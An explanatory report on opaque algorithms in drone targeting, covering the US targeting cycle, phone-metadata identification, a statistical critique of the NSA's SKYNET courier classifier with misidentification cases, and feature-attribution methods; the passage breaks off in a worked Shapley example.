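# Opaque algorithms in drone targeting and the difficulty of questioning their target proposals

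## How people and places are proposed as drone targets

Drone targeting means choosing people, vehicles and buildings for attack by remotely piloted aircraft and deciding whether each attack should go ahead. Armed forces and intelligence agencies do this using phone records, aerial video, informants' reports and information from allied services. Drones collect much of this data with cameras and radio receivers, and may also carry the missile. Software now does part of the sorting that analysts used to do by hand. This sorting sometimes produces a target proposal (militaries say "target nomination"), which is a recommendation, not yet approved by anyone with authority, to strike a person, vehicle or building. A proposal's reviewers are the people who can question it before the strike, including analysts, legal advisers, drone crews and commanders.

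The first US drone strike in Afghanistan, in October 2001, was a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and by 2015 US drones had fired on seven countries, as The Intercept (2015) reported. According to the blog Geographical Imaginations, drawing on the journalist Dana Priest, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, began working together in the months after September 2001 to use mobile phones as "targeting beacons". Over the 2000s this work grew into the analysis of metadata, which includes a communication's time, place and the numbers involved, but not its content. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense announced Project Maven, a programme to detect objects in drone video automatically, as Suchman (2025) describes in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*.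 From October 2023 Israeli forces bombing Gaza used target proposals from the Gospel, which marks buildings, and Lavender, which marks people, according to intelligence sources who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. In 2026 US forces used a later version of Maven against Iran, in a war where drones were one weapon among several. US Central Command confirmed that it used AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions.

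### From raw intelligence to a strike

The US armed forces publish their targeting steps in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the services. It arranges the steps in a cycle of six phases, some of which staffs may carry out at the same time. The manual describes what officers should do, so it is weaker evidence of actual practice than a record of what they did. It also leaves out the CIA, which, according to The Intercept, ran a drone programme in parallel with that of the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC).

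The process begins with collecting far more data than analysts can examine. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (Cook, 2021) cites a RAND estimate that in 2014 analysts had access to as little as 5 per cent of the data from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). In that fraction, an analyst finds something that may deserve attention, perhaps a truck parked in an unusual place or a phone number that a known fighter has called. The Joint Chiefs call this an "emerging target", and nobody yet knows whether it matters.

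To fix the target, operators turn more sensors on it to locate it precisely and confirm what it is. This step should yield "positive identification", which the Joint Chiefs define, without requiring a name, as identification from observing and analysing the target's characteristics by eye or through electronic and other physical signals.

If a person or place looks like a target, the staff open an electronic folder for it, which holds the intelligence, planning data and legal information, and later add it to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, which means giving their view on whether it really does what the proposal claims. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional because vetting every target would overload the agencies. It is meant for targets that the commander thinks the staff may have mischaracterised or that may also have a civilian use. The agencies' answers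 do not limit the commander's authority, so the commander can order a strike even if they disagree with the proposal.

Legal review happens during the next step, validation, which every candidate target must pass. A board or similar body checks the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when a force may fire. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on this check. The lawyer sees the target mainly through its folder, so a wrong label there will carry over into the legal advice unless somebody has caught it earlier.

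Planners then match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs forbid anyone to base a decision on that estimate alone, and if it exceeds a set level, they refer the target to the defence secretary or the president. Otherwise the commander approves a ranked list. By this stage, staff have condensed each folder of evidence into a brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan.

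The summary was shorter still for named people in Yemen and Somalia. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes leaked slides covering 2011 to 2013, which show a proposal passing from the JSOC task force that tracked the person to the regional command, the Joint Chiefs, the defence secretary, a circle of senior advisers and finally the president. The document sent up this chain was a "baseball card", a summary of the person and the case against him. Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* puts the card among the last documents the approving official was likely to see before adding a name to the list. President Obama approved each target this way, but not each strike, so people lower down the chain decided whether the man at a particular place on a particular day was the approved target.

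Of the people involved in a strike, the drone crew see the most of the place but may know the least about the case for targeting it. They may watch a compound for hours, though some operators told The Intercept that it was like "looking through a soda straw". If the aircraft has to leave and no other can take over, surveillance stops, which crews call a "blink". After the strike, a first assessment confirms that the weapon hit and estimates the damage. A fuller assessment covers damage to the target, the munition's performance, harm to civilians and whether to attack again. The Joint Chiefs do not list a separate assessment of whether the target was correctly identified.

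When a target turns up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, there is less time, so staffs use a compressed version of this process: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same standard of diligence but accept that the staff may know less about the target before the strike. They also note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out every step on its own, with a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval. Armed drones fit this description. People still review the target in that case, but they have less material to read and less time to read it.

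### Named individuals, and people who fit a pattern

Some strikes target a named person. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* calls these "personality" strikes and contrasts them with signature strikes, which target unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern. That pattern comes from a "pattern of life", a record of someone's regular movements, contacts and habits that analysts build from surveillance.

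A strike on a named man fails if the person under the aim point is somebody else, or if the man should never have been on the list. A signature strike is proposed without a name, so the case for it rests entirely on inferring what people are from what they do. A reviewer of a named strike can ask whether this is the right man and hope for a yes or no, but a reviewer of a signature strike has to ask what else the behaviour could mean, which has no fixed set of answers to rule out.

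On 29 August 2012, a drone strike killed five men in the Yemeni village of Khashamir. Three unknown young men had come to see an imam named Salem, who met them in the open outside the mosque and brought a relative, a policeman, for protection. Days earlier, Salem had preached against al-Qaeda. E-International Relations judges it "likely" that this was a signature strike, but that is an inference because the family never received an explanation. It is also unknown whether an algorithm played any part. Either way, the data would have been ambiguous, because a record of contacts would have shown that the men met but not why.

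President Obama indicated in 2013 that the United States would phase out signature strikes. The Trump administration reportedly brought them back within months of taking office in 2017.

### How a phone came to stand for a person

An intelligence agency that cannot place an informant near someone can still track that person's phone through a selector (a phone number or SIM card). To find the phone from the air, a drone carries a device that imitates a mobile phone tower, and the phone connects to it without the owner's knowledge. *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location*, on Schneier on Security, explains that the device repeatedly measures the phone's signal strength as the aircraft circles, and each measurement gives a rough distance. That distance places the phone somewhere on a ring around the aircraft, and rings from different points on the circuit cross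 near the phone's location. The NSA's version for JSOC was code-named GILGAMESH.

Tracking a signal gives the location of a phone. Treating that location as a lawful target requires three more assumptions: that the selector belongs to the man the agency wants, that he is carrying the phone at the time, and that he is someone the force may attack. More accurate signal measurements do not help with any of them. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data*, a former JSOC drone operator described how fighters exploited this reliance on phones. They went to meetings, put all their SIM cards in a bag, mixed them up and each left with a different one. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," he said. Military slang distinguished between the phone and the person, according to The Intercept's glossary to its leaked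 drone documents. Operators called neutralising a target's phone a "touchdown" and killing the intended person a "jackpot".

A top-secret document supports the account of GILGAMESH. The more serious claim, relayed by Common Dreams (2014), is that the CIA or the military ordered strikes based on a phone's activity and location without confirming through people on the ground who held it. That claim rests largely on the one anonymous operator, and the many outlets that carried it were repeating a single report by The Intercept. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, gave it some support in April 2014 when he told an audience that the United States "kills people based on metadata". The legal charity Reprieve told the British Parliament in 2021 that the United States had openly admitted "letting a computer decide" who goes on the target list. Hayden's remark does not amount to that admission,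 because an analyst can read metadata without a model. The NSA did build an algorithm called SKYNET to score phone users in Pakistan, but nobody has publicly shown that its scores led to a strike.

### Two meanings of precision

Officials often defend drones as precise. Suchman, building on the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, objects that the word confuses whether the weapon reaches its aim point with whether the person or place there is a legitimate target. Engineers can measure a weapon's accuracy on a test range, but the legitimacy of a target depends on everything in the target folder.

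A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a force improves its missiles' accuracy or its choice of targets. Suppose a missile hits its aim point 95 times in 100, and the aim point is a lawful target 60 times in 100. If the two are independent, 57 strikes in 100 hit a lawful target as intended. A perfectly accurate missile would raise that to 60, and the other 40 strikes would hit the wrong people or the wrong building.

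Actual figures are rare. The Intercept's leaked documents cover five months of strikes by drones and other aircraft in north-eastern Afghanistan, in which US forces killed 155 people, 19 of whom were the intended targets, or "jackpots". The military recorded a success rate of 70 per cent because it divided jackpots by the number of operations and left out the other deaths. It classified the other 136 dead as "enemy killed in action", a label that makes it impossible to tell whether they were civilians, though some may have been fighters standing next to the target. No scoring algorithm appears in these figures, so they are evidence about target identification in general.

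In August 2021, a US drone in Kabul hit its intended target, but the target had been misidentified. The strike killed an aid worker and members of his family. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer for survivors, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that for 19 days the government called the strike "righteous" and claimed to have hit Islamic State operatives, before the Pentagon admitted a mistake.

People who want more AI in targeting and people who want less agree to some extent about where the errors are. Robert Work, who set up Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, said in 2021 that the largest cause of mistaken attacks was "target misidentification". He suggested, as a hypothesis still to be proven, that AI would reduce such errors. Suchman replies that a system learns from data which people have already sorted into categories, and will repeat any flaws in those categories. They disagree about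 what causes misidentification. Software may well help if the main cause is tired analysts missing things in video. But if the problem is that phones are an unreliable way to identify fighters, searching through phones faster will produce the same mistake more often.

### Where the software enters, and what the reviewer cannot see

A decision-support system is software that sorts intelligence and recommends targets or actions but does not fire weapons. Cook, a Canadian air force colonel, places its work between the collection of intelligence and the point when a proposal reaches a human, so it covers finding, much of fixing, and drafting the proposal. He writes that analysts can respond to the system's "cues, alerts, and conclusions" instead of sifting raw data. He notes that many people regard this as a less contentious use of AI than an autonomous weapon, which is fair with regard to firing.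 However, a reviewer who sees only conclusions cannot notice what the system passed over, and faster proposals add to the workload of the agencies that, according to the Joint Chiefs, already cannot vet everything.

How easily a reviewer can check the software's claim also depends on the kind of claim. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, which describe what it does for the enemy. Function usually can't be observed directly, and working it out can take "speculation" as well as reasoning. A reviewer with the video can check the physical claim that an object is a truck, but may have no picture against which to check the functional claim that a man is a courier.

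The Joint Chiefs want each target to come with the reasoning behind it, so that mission planners can test and adjust that reasoning. A proposal is opaque when its reviewer cannot learn the reasoning. The cause can be a complex model, official secrecy, or the way the work is divided, and all three can affect a single proposal.

In an invented case, a legal adviser receives a proposal to strike a farmhouse. Her screen shows the coordinates, a score of 0.91 and the words "probable weapons courier", and she asks why. The score comes from a model that weighs several hundred features of a phone's movements together. Its engineer can list the features but cannot explain, in terms she could check, why this phone scored 0.91 and a neighbour's scored 0.40. Cook calls this the "black box" dilemma and warns that people who cannot follow how a system reaches its conclusions will rarely detect its failures.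 The engineers trained the model on an allied agency's list of known couriers, and the adviser has no clearance to learn how the agency compiled the list. She rings the analyst who forwarded the proposal. He checked the coordinates, but nobody established who lives in the house, because he assumed the phone team had done it and the phone team assumed he would do it from the video.

A simpler model would not have let her see the allied agency's list, and even with a higher clearance she would not have learned that nobody had looked into who lived there.

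## Reading the score of the NSA's phone-data classifier

The legal adviser in the invented farmhouse case had a score of 0.91 and could not find out what it was based on. To work out how likely the phone was to belong to a courier, she would have needed both the system's error rates and an estimate of how many couriers there were among all the phones searched. Error rates for such systems are rarely public, but some appear in slides from June 2012 in which NSA analysts described SKYNET, the programme that scored phone users in Pakistan. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them. Critics suspect that SKYNET played a part in US drone strikes in Pakistan, but this has not been confirmed.

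### Eighty numbers for each phone

NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts already had seven courier phones, each listed as a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity number, and they asked whether software could find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They searched every selector, or phone identifier, that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. One person may have several selectors.

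The software compared how phone owners behaved, whereas the older technique of call chaining followed calls outward from known suspects. A phone could therefore score highly even if its owner had never rung anyone the agency suspected. For each selector, the software computed 80 features, which are numbers summarising how the phone's owner travels, communicates and spends the week. One was the number of different phone masts the handset had connected to, a rough measure of travel, and the couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. Another was the average number of incoming voice calls a day.

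A companion presentation, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), lists more behaviour the NSA looked for, such as only receiving calls, often switching the phone off, swapping SIM cards and making overnight trips. People hiding from surveillance do these things, but so do people who are short of phone credit, share a handset or work away from home.

### From an average courier to a random forest

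The analysts first tried a centroid, which is the average of the known couriers on every feature. In an invented example with two features, the known couriers use 40 masts a week and take two calls a day on average, so the centroid is the point (40, 2). Phones closer to that point score higher, so a phone with 38 masts and three calls scores high and one with five masts and nine calls scores low.

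To test the method, the analysts set aside each of the seven pairs in turn, computed the centroid from the other six and scored the phone they had left out. They did this because a phone used to build a model may be easier for it to identify than a new one, and the agency wanted to find couriers it did not yet know about. For comparison, the analysts also scored phones drawn at random from the Pakistani population, and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

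The system marks a phone as a possible target if its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, the share of non-targets that the system wrongly marks, but raises the miss rate, the share of targets that it fails to mark. The analysts compared their methods at the threshold where each missed half of the couriers. The centroid then wrongly marked 20 per cent of the random phones, or 43 per cent when the analysts used only the features labelled "outgoing". Tossing a coin for each phone would have marked 50 per cent.

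The centroid had looked better in earlier experiments, but the analysts noted that it did "much worse" against phones that were active in Pakistan, had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. A false alarm rate therefore applies to the particular group of innocent people it was measured on, and it can change a great deal with a different group.

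A random forest did far better. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it used more than 30 masts in a week and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The software usually builds each tree from a different random sample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each branch, so that the trees make different mistakes. The score is the share of trees that classify the phone as a courier's. Because each tree can combine several conditions, the forest can single out phones with heavy travel and few calls without marking everyone who travels a lot.

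If the adviser's 0.91 came from a forest of this kind, it would mean that 91 per cent of the trees classified the phone as a courier's, not that 91 per cent of phones with that score belong to couriers. Reading the trees would not give her a usable reason for the score, because there may be hundreds of them, all applying different tests. Methods for explaining such scores exist, but the NSA analysts mention none.

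The analysts trained the forest to tell six of the couriers from 100,000 random selectors, then checked whether it could find the one they had held out. At the threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18 per cent. To get more training examples, they searched Anchory, a store of NSA intelligence reports, for reports containing the word "courier" and what appears to be an office code. They kept the mobile numbers in these reports that had "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these selectors to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

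The table gives the main results. The analysts measured the false alarm rate and the mean reciprocal rank on a test set of 100,000 selectors. For the last two columns, they ran the forest on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the highest-scoring ones the NSA already had under surveillance (the NSA calls these "tasked").

| Training data | Method | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Already tasked, top 500 | Already tasked, top 100 |
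|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 (simulated) | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Known couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and Anchory selectors | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

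To calculate the mean reciprocal rank, the analysts took the place of each left-out courier in the ranking, turned it into a fraction (a tenth for tenth place) and averaged the fractions. One or two couriers near the very top can produce an average of about a tenth, even when the typical courier ranks far below tenth. At a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, a courier in the middle of the group had about 180 innocent phones ranked above it. The measure also got worse after the analysts added the Anchory selectors, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14, even though the false alarm rate fell more than twentyfold. The middle of the group probably moved up while the best-placed couriers slipped a few places.

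### How far the test can be trusted

The false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent represents only eight selectors out of 100,000. There were even fewer couriers' phones, only seven. Half of seven is three or four, so the threshold depends on the scores of one or two phones in the middle of the group. If one of those couriers had stayed at home for a week, the threshold might have moved, and there might have been two false alarms, or 50, instead of eight. If the analysts had fixed the threshold beforehand and found four of the seven couriers, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from about 18 to 90 per cent.

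The statistician Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of the test in 2016. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes his remarks to Ars Technica. He correctly said that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He also said that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit".

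That second criticism was conditional, and its condition does not hold for the couriers. The NSA analysts wrote that they held out each pair in turn and tried to find it after training on the others. There were seven such tests, and at the reported threshold the random forest missed half of the couriers. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, which repeats Ball's criticism, describes a single successful test in which the software was given six identities and found the seventh.

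Ball's objection may still apply to the innocent phones. The analysts trained the forest on 100,000 random selectors and reported results for "100k Test Selectors", but did not say whether these were different phones. If they were the same, the forest had already been trained to treat them as innocent and would wrongly flag fewer of them than of new phones, making the reported false alarm rate too low, perhaps by a lot. It is also unclear whether the seven pairs belonged to seven different men. If one courier had two SIM cards, holding out one while training on the other would be a very easy test.

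CorpWatch adds that some of the "innocent" 100,000 may have been terrorists, in which case the NSA was training the model to ignore people like them. This matters less for couriers than it seems, because if there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million selectors, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two.

The Anchory selectors are a bigger worry. A number can appear in a report about couriers because it belongs to a courier's cousin, or because an analyst was ruling it out. Since the analysts kept only numbers whose travel they already found interesting, the forest was partly learning their idea of how a courier travels. The lower false alarm rate may show that the model had become better at picking out numbers that fit that idea.

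### From eight false alarms to 4,400

Even if the false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent is correct, it is only the chance that the system marks an innocent person's phone. A reviewer needs the chance that a marked phone belongs to an innocent person, which also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population searched.

The analysts gave no estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the system would find 50 of them at a 50 per cent miss rate. It would also wrongly mark 0.008 per cent of the other 55 million selectors, which is 4,400. Couriers would then account for 50 of the 4,450 phones marked, so the positive predictive value, meaning the share of those marked who are real targets, would be about 1.1 per cent.

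| Couriers among 55 million selectors | False alarm rate | Couriers marked | Others marked | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

A marked phone would be more likely than not to belong to a courier only if there were more than 8,800 couriers. The estimate of 4,400 false alarms is uncertain because it scales up a count of eight. Given chance variation in such a small count, the result is compatible with about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms. That range does not account for the doubts about the test.

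A positive predictive value of around 1 per cent is plausible for this kind of work. After 2001 the NSA searched US phone records for terrorist networks under a programme called Stellar Wind and passed tips to the FBI. According to CorpWatch, so many of the suspicious numbers turned out to be takeaway restaurants that the FBI called them "Pizza Hut cases", and its director, Robert Mueller, estimated that 99 per cent of the tips came to nothing. Stellar Wind mapped networks of calls, while SKYNET's courier model compared behaviour, so the figure cannot be applied to SKYNET, but it shows that an agency can run a real programme with about that success rate.

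The NSA analysts looked at the 500 highest scorers rather than proposing to work through 4,400 names. They found that 21 of the 500 were already tasked, which they took as a sign that they were "on the right track". A random 500 would have included 0.64 tasked selectors on average, so the model was clearly detecting something. But the same baseline implies that roughly one selector in 780 was tasked, or about 70,000 if it applies to all 55 million, and these cannot all have been al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included supposed al-Qaeda and Taliban affiliates, members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The NSA had reasons to watch all of these people, but that does not make them couriers. The analysts also did not state whether they removed the Anchory selectors, which came from the agency's own reports,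 before counting. Some of these were probably tasked already, and a random forest trained on them would tend to rank them highly.

The slides show nothing about the other 479 selectors in the top 500 except that many had "interesting travel patterns". Even if Pakistan had 100 couriers and all of them were in the top 500, four out of five people on that list would not be couriers. The test suggests that most couriers would not be in the top 500. Eight in 100,000 innocent phones scored above the median courier, so that courier would rank about 4,400th among 55 million phones.

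### What a second source adds

A low positive predictive value does not make the score worthless. Evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it turns up for real targets than for other people. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

With 100 couriers among 55 million selectors, the odds that a phone picked at random is a courier's are about 1 to 550,000. The system marks 50 per cent of couriers and 0.008 per cent of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 6,250. That is very strong evidence, which few informants could match. But because the starting odds were so long, it raises them only to 1 to 88, the 1.1 per cent in the table, so the owner of a marked phone is still almost certainly not a courier.

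Suppose an informant who knows nothing of the phone data names the phone's owner as a courier. Among the people the system has marked, he would name 80 per cent of the couriers and 4 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 20. If there are 100 couriers, the odds rise from 1:88 to 20:88, and the probability from 1.1 per cent to about 19 per cent. Confirmation from a second independent source of the same quality would bring the probability to about 82 per cent, and from a third to about 99 per cent. If there are 1,000 couriers, the first informant alone raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. A careful reviewer could therefore start from a SKYNET score and reach a well-founded identification, given enough evidence from other sources.

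Checking a marked phone against new evidence helps only if that evidence is independent of the score. Suppose an analyst opens the phone's records and sees that it travels often between Peshawar and Lahore and is often switched off. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the model marked the phone for behaviour like this, and the innocent phones it marked will mostly show it too. If the analyst would see the pattern in 95 per cent of the marked couriers and 90 per cent of the other marked phone users, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which raises the probability that the phone belongs to a courier from 1.1 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

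The NSA planned for people to check the results. A slide in the companion presentation published by The Intercept calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports, add value and set priorities. Nearly all the checks it proposes are further searches of phone records. The analyst looks for common routes and meeting places, lists every phone present at a meeting place at the right time, and looks for shared contacts and for a "sidekick" who makes the same journey. The analyst also compares the results with selectors already under suspicion. Some of this may add a little, because the courier model did not use call chaining, so a call to a known suspect would be partly new information. But a man who makes the journey for ordinary reasons will also have travelling companions and meet people when he arrives, so none of these checks would show why he travelled.

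An air strike in Afghanistan on 2 September 2010 shows how phone records can mislead people who treat them as confirmation. NATO's force announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban figure, in Takhar province. According to CorpWatch, a detainee had given interrogators a mobile number that he said was Amin's. Analysts mapped the calls from that phone, then the calls made by the people who had received them. The map included some of the most important people in the province and some calls to the real Amin, as one might expect of a Taliban shadow governor's phone.

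The phone belonged to Zabet Amanullah, a well-known local figure who was travelling in the convoy of his nephew, a parliamentary candidate. A jet bombed his car and a helicopter gunship fired on others in the convoy. Amin was alive in Pakistan and later gave an interview. A prominent man in Takhar would have had much the same call map whether or not he was with the Taliban, so the map could hardly help to decide which of the two men held the phone. Kate Clark, a former BBC reporter who knew Amanullah, said the military told her it had not checked the detainee's original claim. Local television news would have shown that Amin and Amanullah were different people. CorpWatch uses the case to illustrate the dangers of social network analysis software, but does not report that any model scored the phone. The case is evidence about checking phone data against other phone data, and a jet and a helicopter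 carried out the attack, not a drone.

### How a reporter came to score highest

One slide shows a journey on a map and names the probable owner of the phone as Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His selector scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Some later accounts say he scored highest of all 55 million, but the analysts did not write that. The slide gives his watch-list number, labels him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and gives his employer as Al Jazeera.

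He probably ended up on that slide because the forest gave his phone a high score and the analysts then picked out a route they already considered important. The companion presentation has one query for phones travelling between Peshawar and Lahore, and another for people who make that trip and also occasionally visit the town of Akora Khattak. A reporter covering the Taliban and al-Qaeda from Islamabad has good reason to travel such roads.

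Zaidan also has to deal with the same people as a courier does, on their terms. He interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received recordings from him. In 2002, The Intercept reports, a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice. Phone records of the two men would have shown them at the same place at the same time. Bin Laden worried that the Americans might be tracking journalists, Zaidan in particular, and wrote in 2010 that someone might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting. Sources who fear this are likely to make a reporter travel and communicate cautiously too. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan described reporters as "some sort of go-between" for parties who are not talking to each other. That is close to what a courier does, except for the purpose, which none of the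 behaviour listed in the slides would reveal.

In one sense the model worked, because the analysts had asked for people who used their phones like couriers and it found one. But its false alarm rate is an average over everyone, including tens of millions of people who seldom travel and were never likely to be marked. Suppose that one selector in 1,000 belongs to someone whose work takes them along these routes, such as a reporter, trader or driver, and that all 4,400 false alarms fall on this group. The group would have 55,000 selectors and a false alarm rate of 8 per cent, a thousand times the advertised figure. A reviewer who knows that the marked person is a journalist should consider a rate closer to 8 per cent.

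SKYNET was probably not the origin of the al-Qaeda label. Zaidan already had a number in the government's database of over a million suspected terrorists, so The Intercept concluded that an intelligence file on him existed before the programme scored his phone. The analysts must have seen it as a success when a listed man ranked near the top. How much this confirmed depends on why he was listed, which is not in the slides and which the government has not explained. If officials had listed him because of his meetings with al-Qaeda, the listing and the high score both came from his reporting, and their agreement confirmed very little.

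Good independent evidence was available, and it contradicted the result. Zaidan published his interviews and, CorpWatch reports, objected that the analysis ignored years of television reports showing where he had been and whom he had met. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda members saw him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with. In one letter, bin Laden discussed how to influence a documentary Zaidan was making while staying out of its details, which would be odd if Zaidan were a member of al-Qaeda. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) protested that treating a reporter's legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism would have a chilling effect on the press. Zaidan denies belonging to either group, and later sued the US government over his suspected place on a kill list. Even without this evidence, the analysts had reason to doubt their result,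 because the slide included the words "works for Al Jazeera".

### Whether SKYNET led to deaths

The most serious accusation is in the title of Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, which summarises an analysis of the leaked slides. The analysis links the error rates to the death toll of the drone campaign in Pakistan, but several steps between them are missing. The slides describe how the NSA marked phones but contain nothing about what happened to the owners. Nextgov noted at the time that SKYNET's purpose was unclear and that it might have served only to monitor suspects' travel.

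In a Guardian article replying to these accounts, the journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's information to choose targets, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. The slides partly support his doubts. In June 2012, eight years after the strikes in Pakistan began, the analysts called their findings preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. It also seems unlikely that a high score was enough to get someone killed, because a single run of the better model would have marked over 4,000 phones, while the US carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan over more than a decade.

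The classifier could still have played a smaller role in strikes. The companion presentation describes a working system that included the courier model among several components, and it shows results from November 2011. A score could have led the agency to put a phone under surveillance, and that surveillance could have led to a strike months later. No published document shows this happening, but the files that would show it are secret.

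Just Security considers it unlikely that officials let the program pick targets alone. It expects that metadata analysis was one of several sources that analysts, drone operators and commanders used, as in Afghanistan. It also sees no reason for the law to treat such a program differently from an informant, who can also be wrong. But the difference matters in practice to a reviewer, because an informant usually names a few people he has met or heard about, while SKYNET picked its suspects from 55 million selectors. Even a very low false alarm rate could therefore leave most of those suspects innocent. If an analyst passes on the words "suspected courier" without saying how the suspicion arose, the next person can't tell whether it came from an informant or the program.

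How often that happened, if at all, depends on what the NSA did with the names. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the information on people SKYNET identified.

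## Asking the system for its reasons

Suppose the legal adviser in the farmhouse case has learned the system's error rates and worked out that about one marked phone in ten belongs to a courier. She still has to decide about this particular phone, so she asks again why it scored 0.91. The answer she could get depends on the kind of system that produced the score. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems and notes that much of the systems' design may be classified. Outsiders therefore mostly do not know which explanations, if any, reviewers receive before a strike by drone or any other weapon. But the explanation methods are public, and so are experiments on how people use them.

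### What four kinds of system can show

The oldest systems follow written rules. Military decision-support systems date from the 1970s, and Wood and colleagues describe the early ones as intricate decision trees built by hand. Palantir, a US software company, claims that its data platform MetaConstellation still alerts operators when data satisfy rules they have set. Suppose a rule marks any phone that has visited two listed compounds in a week and called a listed number. A reviewer can read the rule and check each condition against the records, but she can't learn from it how many innocent people meet the conditions, or why whoever wrote it chose two visits rather than five. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) call rule-based systems generally transparent, but add that a system people could understand in principle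 may still be too large for them to work through in practice.

SKYNET's best results came from a random forest. A reviewer could see the features and the phone's value for each, but she could not get a usable reason from the hundreds of trees. The trees also contain no explanation of why couriers behave as they do.

A neural network that detects objects in images passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. During training, software adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the network's labels match the ones people gave to example pictures. The reviewer sees a box around something, the label "truck" and a confidence score. There may be millions of weights, and no single one represents a wheel or a windscreen, so reading them would not help her. She can, however, check the label against the picture. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque detector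 flags an unarmed person as a threat. An official looks at the footage, sees no weapon and takes the matter no further, without knowing why the detector made the error.

Vendors also advertise large language models for writing briefings and reports from intelligence. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The reviewer could see the summary, the documents behind it and often a passage of reasoning that the model produced before its answer. To find what the summary left out, she would have to read the original documents, which the summary was meant to spare her. The company Primer markets software for a similar task. It picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and condenses it into bullet points. Wood and colleagues worry that such a system might treat a harmless local expression as suspicious. Someone reading the English bullet point would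 not know to ask about the expression.

### Dividing a score among its features

Feature attribution divides a score among the features that went into it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, class this as a local explanation, which concerns a single result. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example its training data and known biases.

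One widely used method applies a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this phone's score and the average score.

A hypothetical model scores phones on three features: how much the phone travels, what share of its calls are incoming, and how often its owner changes SIM cards. The adviser's phone scores 0.91 and the average phone 0.01. To see what each feature contributes, the software keeps the adviser's phone's values for some features, replaces the others with values from randomly chosen phones, and averages the resulting scores.

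| Values kept from this phone | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Travel | 0.13 |
| Calls | 0.07 |
| SIM changes | 0.04 |
| Travel and calls | 0.61 |
| Travel and SIM changes | 0.28 |
| Calls and SIM changes | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.91 |

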